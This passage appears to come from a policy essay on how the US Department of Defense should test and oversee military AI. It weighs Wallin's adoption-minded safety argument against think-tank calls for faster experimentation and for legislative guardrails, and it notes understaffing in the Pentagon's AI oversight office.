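Wallin wants the DoD to adopt AI, and he sees safety partly as a way to sustain that adoption. He has criticized excessive process, but he and his co-authors also warned that accidents could set military AI back. CNAS's *How do we ensure safe and effective military AI?* (2025), which introduces a video about his first testing report, describes his approach as balancing "opportunity with responsible risk management", with tests that keep up with the technology.

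The warning about accidents is a good argument to make to a DoD that wants to move fast, because it appeals to the department's own interests. But it works best for failures the public will see, such as a drone crashing into a town. If a classified targeting aid recommends the wrong building, the public may never learn that software was involved, so the DoD has less reason to fear a backlash. The argument for testing such a system has to be based more on the harm itself than on the risk to adoption.

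*AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, puts more weight on the dangers of delay. It argues that militaries have lost battles and even wars by adapting too slowly, and that the DoD should "aggressively begin experimenting" with AI agents. Wallin could accept much of this, since a planning agent that fails in an exercise does little damage and testers can learn from the failure. It is harder to decide when to let officers use the agent's work in a real operation, and fast, impressive exercises would not be enough to settle that.

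Testing is also only part of what slows the DoD's adoption of AI. Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as his case study. If something else is holding a program up, cutting tests could add risk without speeding up adoption much.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants firmer limits than Wallin's recommendations to the DoD would provide. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, it calls on Congress to use the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. The DoD's new board could not waive limits set in law. The department may also lack the staff to police itself. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled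 only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. Legislation would not fix that unless Congress also ensured that the DoD had enough staff to carry out the law.
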